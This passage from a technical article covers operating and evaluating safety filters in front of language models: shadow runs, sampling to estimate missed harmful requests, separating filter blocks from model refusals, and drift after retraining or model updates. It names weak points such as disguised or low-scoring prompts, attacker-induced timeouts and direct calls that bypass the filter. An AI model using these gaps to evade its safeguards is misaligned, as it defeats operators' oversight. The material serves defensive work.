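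The silent run that follows works like Anthropic's month-long shadow deployment. If the filter would have flagged 0.05% of a million requests, reviewers can read all 500 and sort them into correct flags and mistakes. The run should last long enough to include weekends and the service's busiest hours. It is a good way to measure false alarms and delay, but not harmful requests that the filter misses.

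### Estimating the misses

Users may complain when the filter wrongly blocks them but usually won't when they get a harmful answer, so the operator has to check traffic that the filter passed to find misses. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) treats this as estimating a prevalence. If a share $p$ of the $N$ passed items is harmful, the number of misses is $pN$.

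The simplest method is to draw a random sample of passed requests, with their answers, and send it to the strongest judge available. People then review whatever the judge flags. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of finding no misses among $n$ requests is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

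Finding no misses in 1,000 requests shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To rule out a miss rate above 1 in 100,000, the operator needs about 300,000 requests without a miss. If a sample of $n$ requests contains one miss, the upper bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the operator needs about 470,000 requests.

The Claude judge in the earlier budget costs \$8.20 per thousand checks, so 300,000 checks cost \$2,460. Human review may cost more, because a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests will produce about 300 false flags for people to read. The judge will also miss some harmful requests. If it catches 80% of them, the bound becomes $3/(0.8n)$ and the sample has to grow to 375,000. An operator can estimate the judge's recall by mixing known harmful requests into the sample. The judge should be a different model from the second stage, or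 it may repeat the second stage's mistakes.

Even a sample of this size gives only a rough estimate of recall. The cascade in the million-request example blocked about 86 harmful requests and passed 14. At that rate, a sample of 300,000 passed requests would contain about four misses. Finding four is consistent with 4 to 34 misses per million, which puts the cascade's recall between 72% and 96%.

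### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Misses are usually more common among requests that scored just below a threshold, so checking more of those yields more misses for the same work. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system for online platforms that combines this kind of model-guided sampling with labels from a language model, and produces daily estimates with confidence intervals. To keep the estimate unbiased, the operator weights each group of requests by its share of the traffic:

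$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of passed traffic that falls in group $h$, $n_h$ is the number of requests checked in that group, and $k_h$ is the number of misses among them.

Suppose 12 of the 14 misses per million are among the 100,000 highest-scoring passed requests. These include the ones the second stage cleared and those just below the first stage's threshold. The most efficient split of the work is then:

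| Group, per million passed requests | Actual misses | Requests to check | Misses the checks should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 highest-scoring | 12 | 57,000 | 6.8 |
| Other 900,000 | 2 | 70,000 | 0.16 |

These 127,000 checks estimate the miss rate about as precisely as 300,000 random ones, and they give the builder about seven misses to learn from instead of four.

The saving depends on the assumption that low-scoring requests contain few misses, and the smaller sample can barely test that assumption. There is an 86% chance that its 70,000 low-scoring requests will contain no misses. By the rule of three, that result would still allow up to 39 misses per million in the low-scoring group, nearly three times the assumed total. Proving that the overall miss rate is below one in 100,000 would still take close to 300,000 checks, most of them on low-scoring requests.

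The low-scoring misses also tend to be the most important to find. They include harmful requests that the filter confidently rated harmless because of a disguise, an unfamiliar language or a specialist term. An operator can look for some of these by sampling long inputs, less common languages and agent sessions more heavily, whatever their scores. A new disguise may fit none of those groups, so the operator should always check a purely random sample too.

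### Telling a filter's block from the model's refusal

When a service refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from either the filter or the model it protects. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a Safety Index in December that shows why this distinction matters. The index combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, and gives more weight to the refusals. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, and pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same kind of harm.

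The index tests closed models through their makers' APIs, where a refusal can come from the provider's filter, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, so all their refusals come from the model. This is a reasonable way to measure what a determined user would encounter. But if a closed model outscores an open one, the difference may come from the filter rather than the model's training. A company that plans to put its own filter in front of the open model would have to test that combination itself.

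The API's response often shows whether the filter or the model refused a request. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service returns either an error or a response with the finish reason "content_filter" when its filter finds harmful content. A model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. An operator should record blocks, fallbacks and written refusals separately, and should not count network errors as any of these.

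Those counts still don't show what each layer could do alone. Suppose a service receives 100 harmful test requests. The filter blocks 80, the model refuses 15 of the other 20, and the remaining five get harmful answers. With the filter off, the model might refuse 90 of the 100. The filter would then reduce harmful answers only from ten to five, even though the counts make it look far more important than the model.

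A provider can run this comparison by switching off its filter in a test system. A customer can switch off its own filter but not the provider's, so it never learns how the model would have answered a request the provider blocked.

### Outages and ways around the filter

A filter that times out returns no result, so the service needs a rule for what to do next. AI in Testing Daily recommends that the app stop safely, log the failure and send nothing unscreened. Under that rule, if the filter is unavailable for 0.1% of a million requests, the service refuses 1,000 of them, more than the 585 or so that the cascade in the earlier example blocks.

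Those 1,000 requests would include only 0.1 harmful ones on average if outages happened at random, but an attacker may be able to cause a timeout, for example by sending a very long input or flooding the service. An agent that can make payments should therefore stop when the filter fails. A service with lower stakes could send unscreened requests to a less capable fallback model. If only the second stage fails, the service can keep answering the 95% of requests that the first stage passes and apply the stricter rule to the rest. Builders should deliberately cause a timeout and a server error in a test system and check what the user receives.

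Software can also reach the protected model without passing through the filter. For example, a background task that summarises emails overnight may use an old key to call the model directly. *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* recommends blocking all direct calls and then attempting one as a test. Operators can also compare the number of calls on the provider's bill with the number of decisions in the filter's log. If the bill shows more, some requests are bypassing the filter.

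### Changes in traffic and retraining

A threshold that suited the traffic at launch may stop suiting it when a new group of customers arrives or users start pasting in longer documents. A change in the escalation rate is the easiest early sign to spot. On 10,000 requests a day with a normal rate of 5%, chance moves the daily figure by about 0.4 percentage points either way, so a day at 6% is worth investigating. A fall matters as much as a rise, because it may mean that harmful requests have started to score lower. An operator can tell a change in traffic from a change in the filter by scoring the same set of requests every week. This is especially useful with a hosted filter, which the vendor may update without the customer noticing.

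The operator will eventually retrain the filter on its mistakes. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, SecWest's summary of a conference talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, describes a process in which AI agents keep attacking the live filter. Confirmed misses and wrongly blocked requests go into the next round of training. A new version replaces the old one only if recall does not drop and false positives stay within a set limit.

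That rule needs to apply to each kind of attack, not just to the average. MTK checks a prompt by comparing its hidden states with stored examples. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the stored examples with ones resembling a family of attacks it had missed on Llama 3, recall on that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. The change would still have passed a rule based on the average over all twelve, which rose from 72% to 75%. On Mistral, the same change cut recall on the other families from 47% to under 10% and didn't improve recall on the targeted one.

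A builder can guard against this by setting a limit for each category, such as a drop in recall of at most two points, and testing enough examples to detect a drop of that size. The test set should include attacks the builder has never used in training, because the new version will do well on mistakes it has learned from.

### When the protected model changes

Replacing the protected model changes the hidden states that a provider's probe reads. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), Shire and Kim kept probes and their thresholds fixed while replacing the underlying model. The thresholds were set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one.

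In the worst case, moving from the base version of Mistral 7B to its instruction-trained version raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another case, a routine update from one instruction-trained version to the next cut recall from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison because the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but their scores had shifted relative to the threshold. Switching from a base model to an instruction-trained one is a bigger change than most production updates, so the ten increases probably overstate how often a provider would see this.

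The first repair, which takes little work, is to reset the threshold using the new model's scores on the same harmless prompts that set the original threshold. In nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, false positives returned to within 2% of the target rate, with no new labels. Recall did not always recover. In the worst case above, it was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the repair. So the provider also has to rerun the filter on its labelled harmful prompts, and retrain the probe if recall has dropped below the limit.

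A customer can keep the same threshold for its text filter but still has to retest the complete service, because a more capable model may answer more of the requests that the filter misses.
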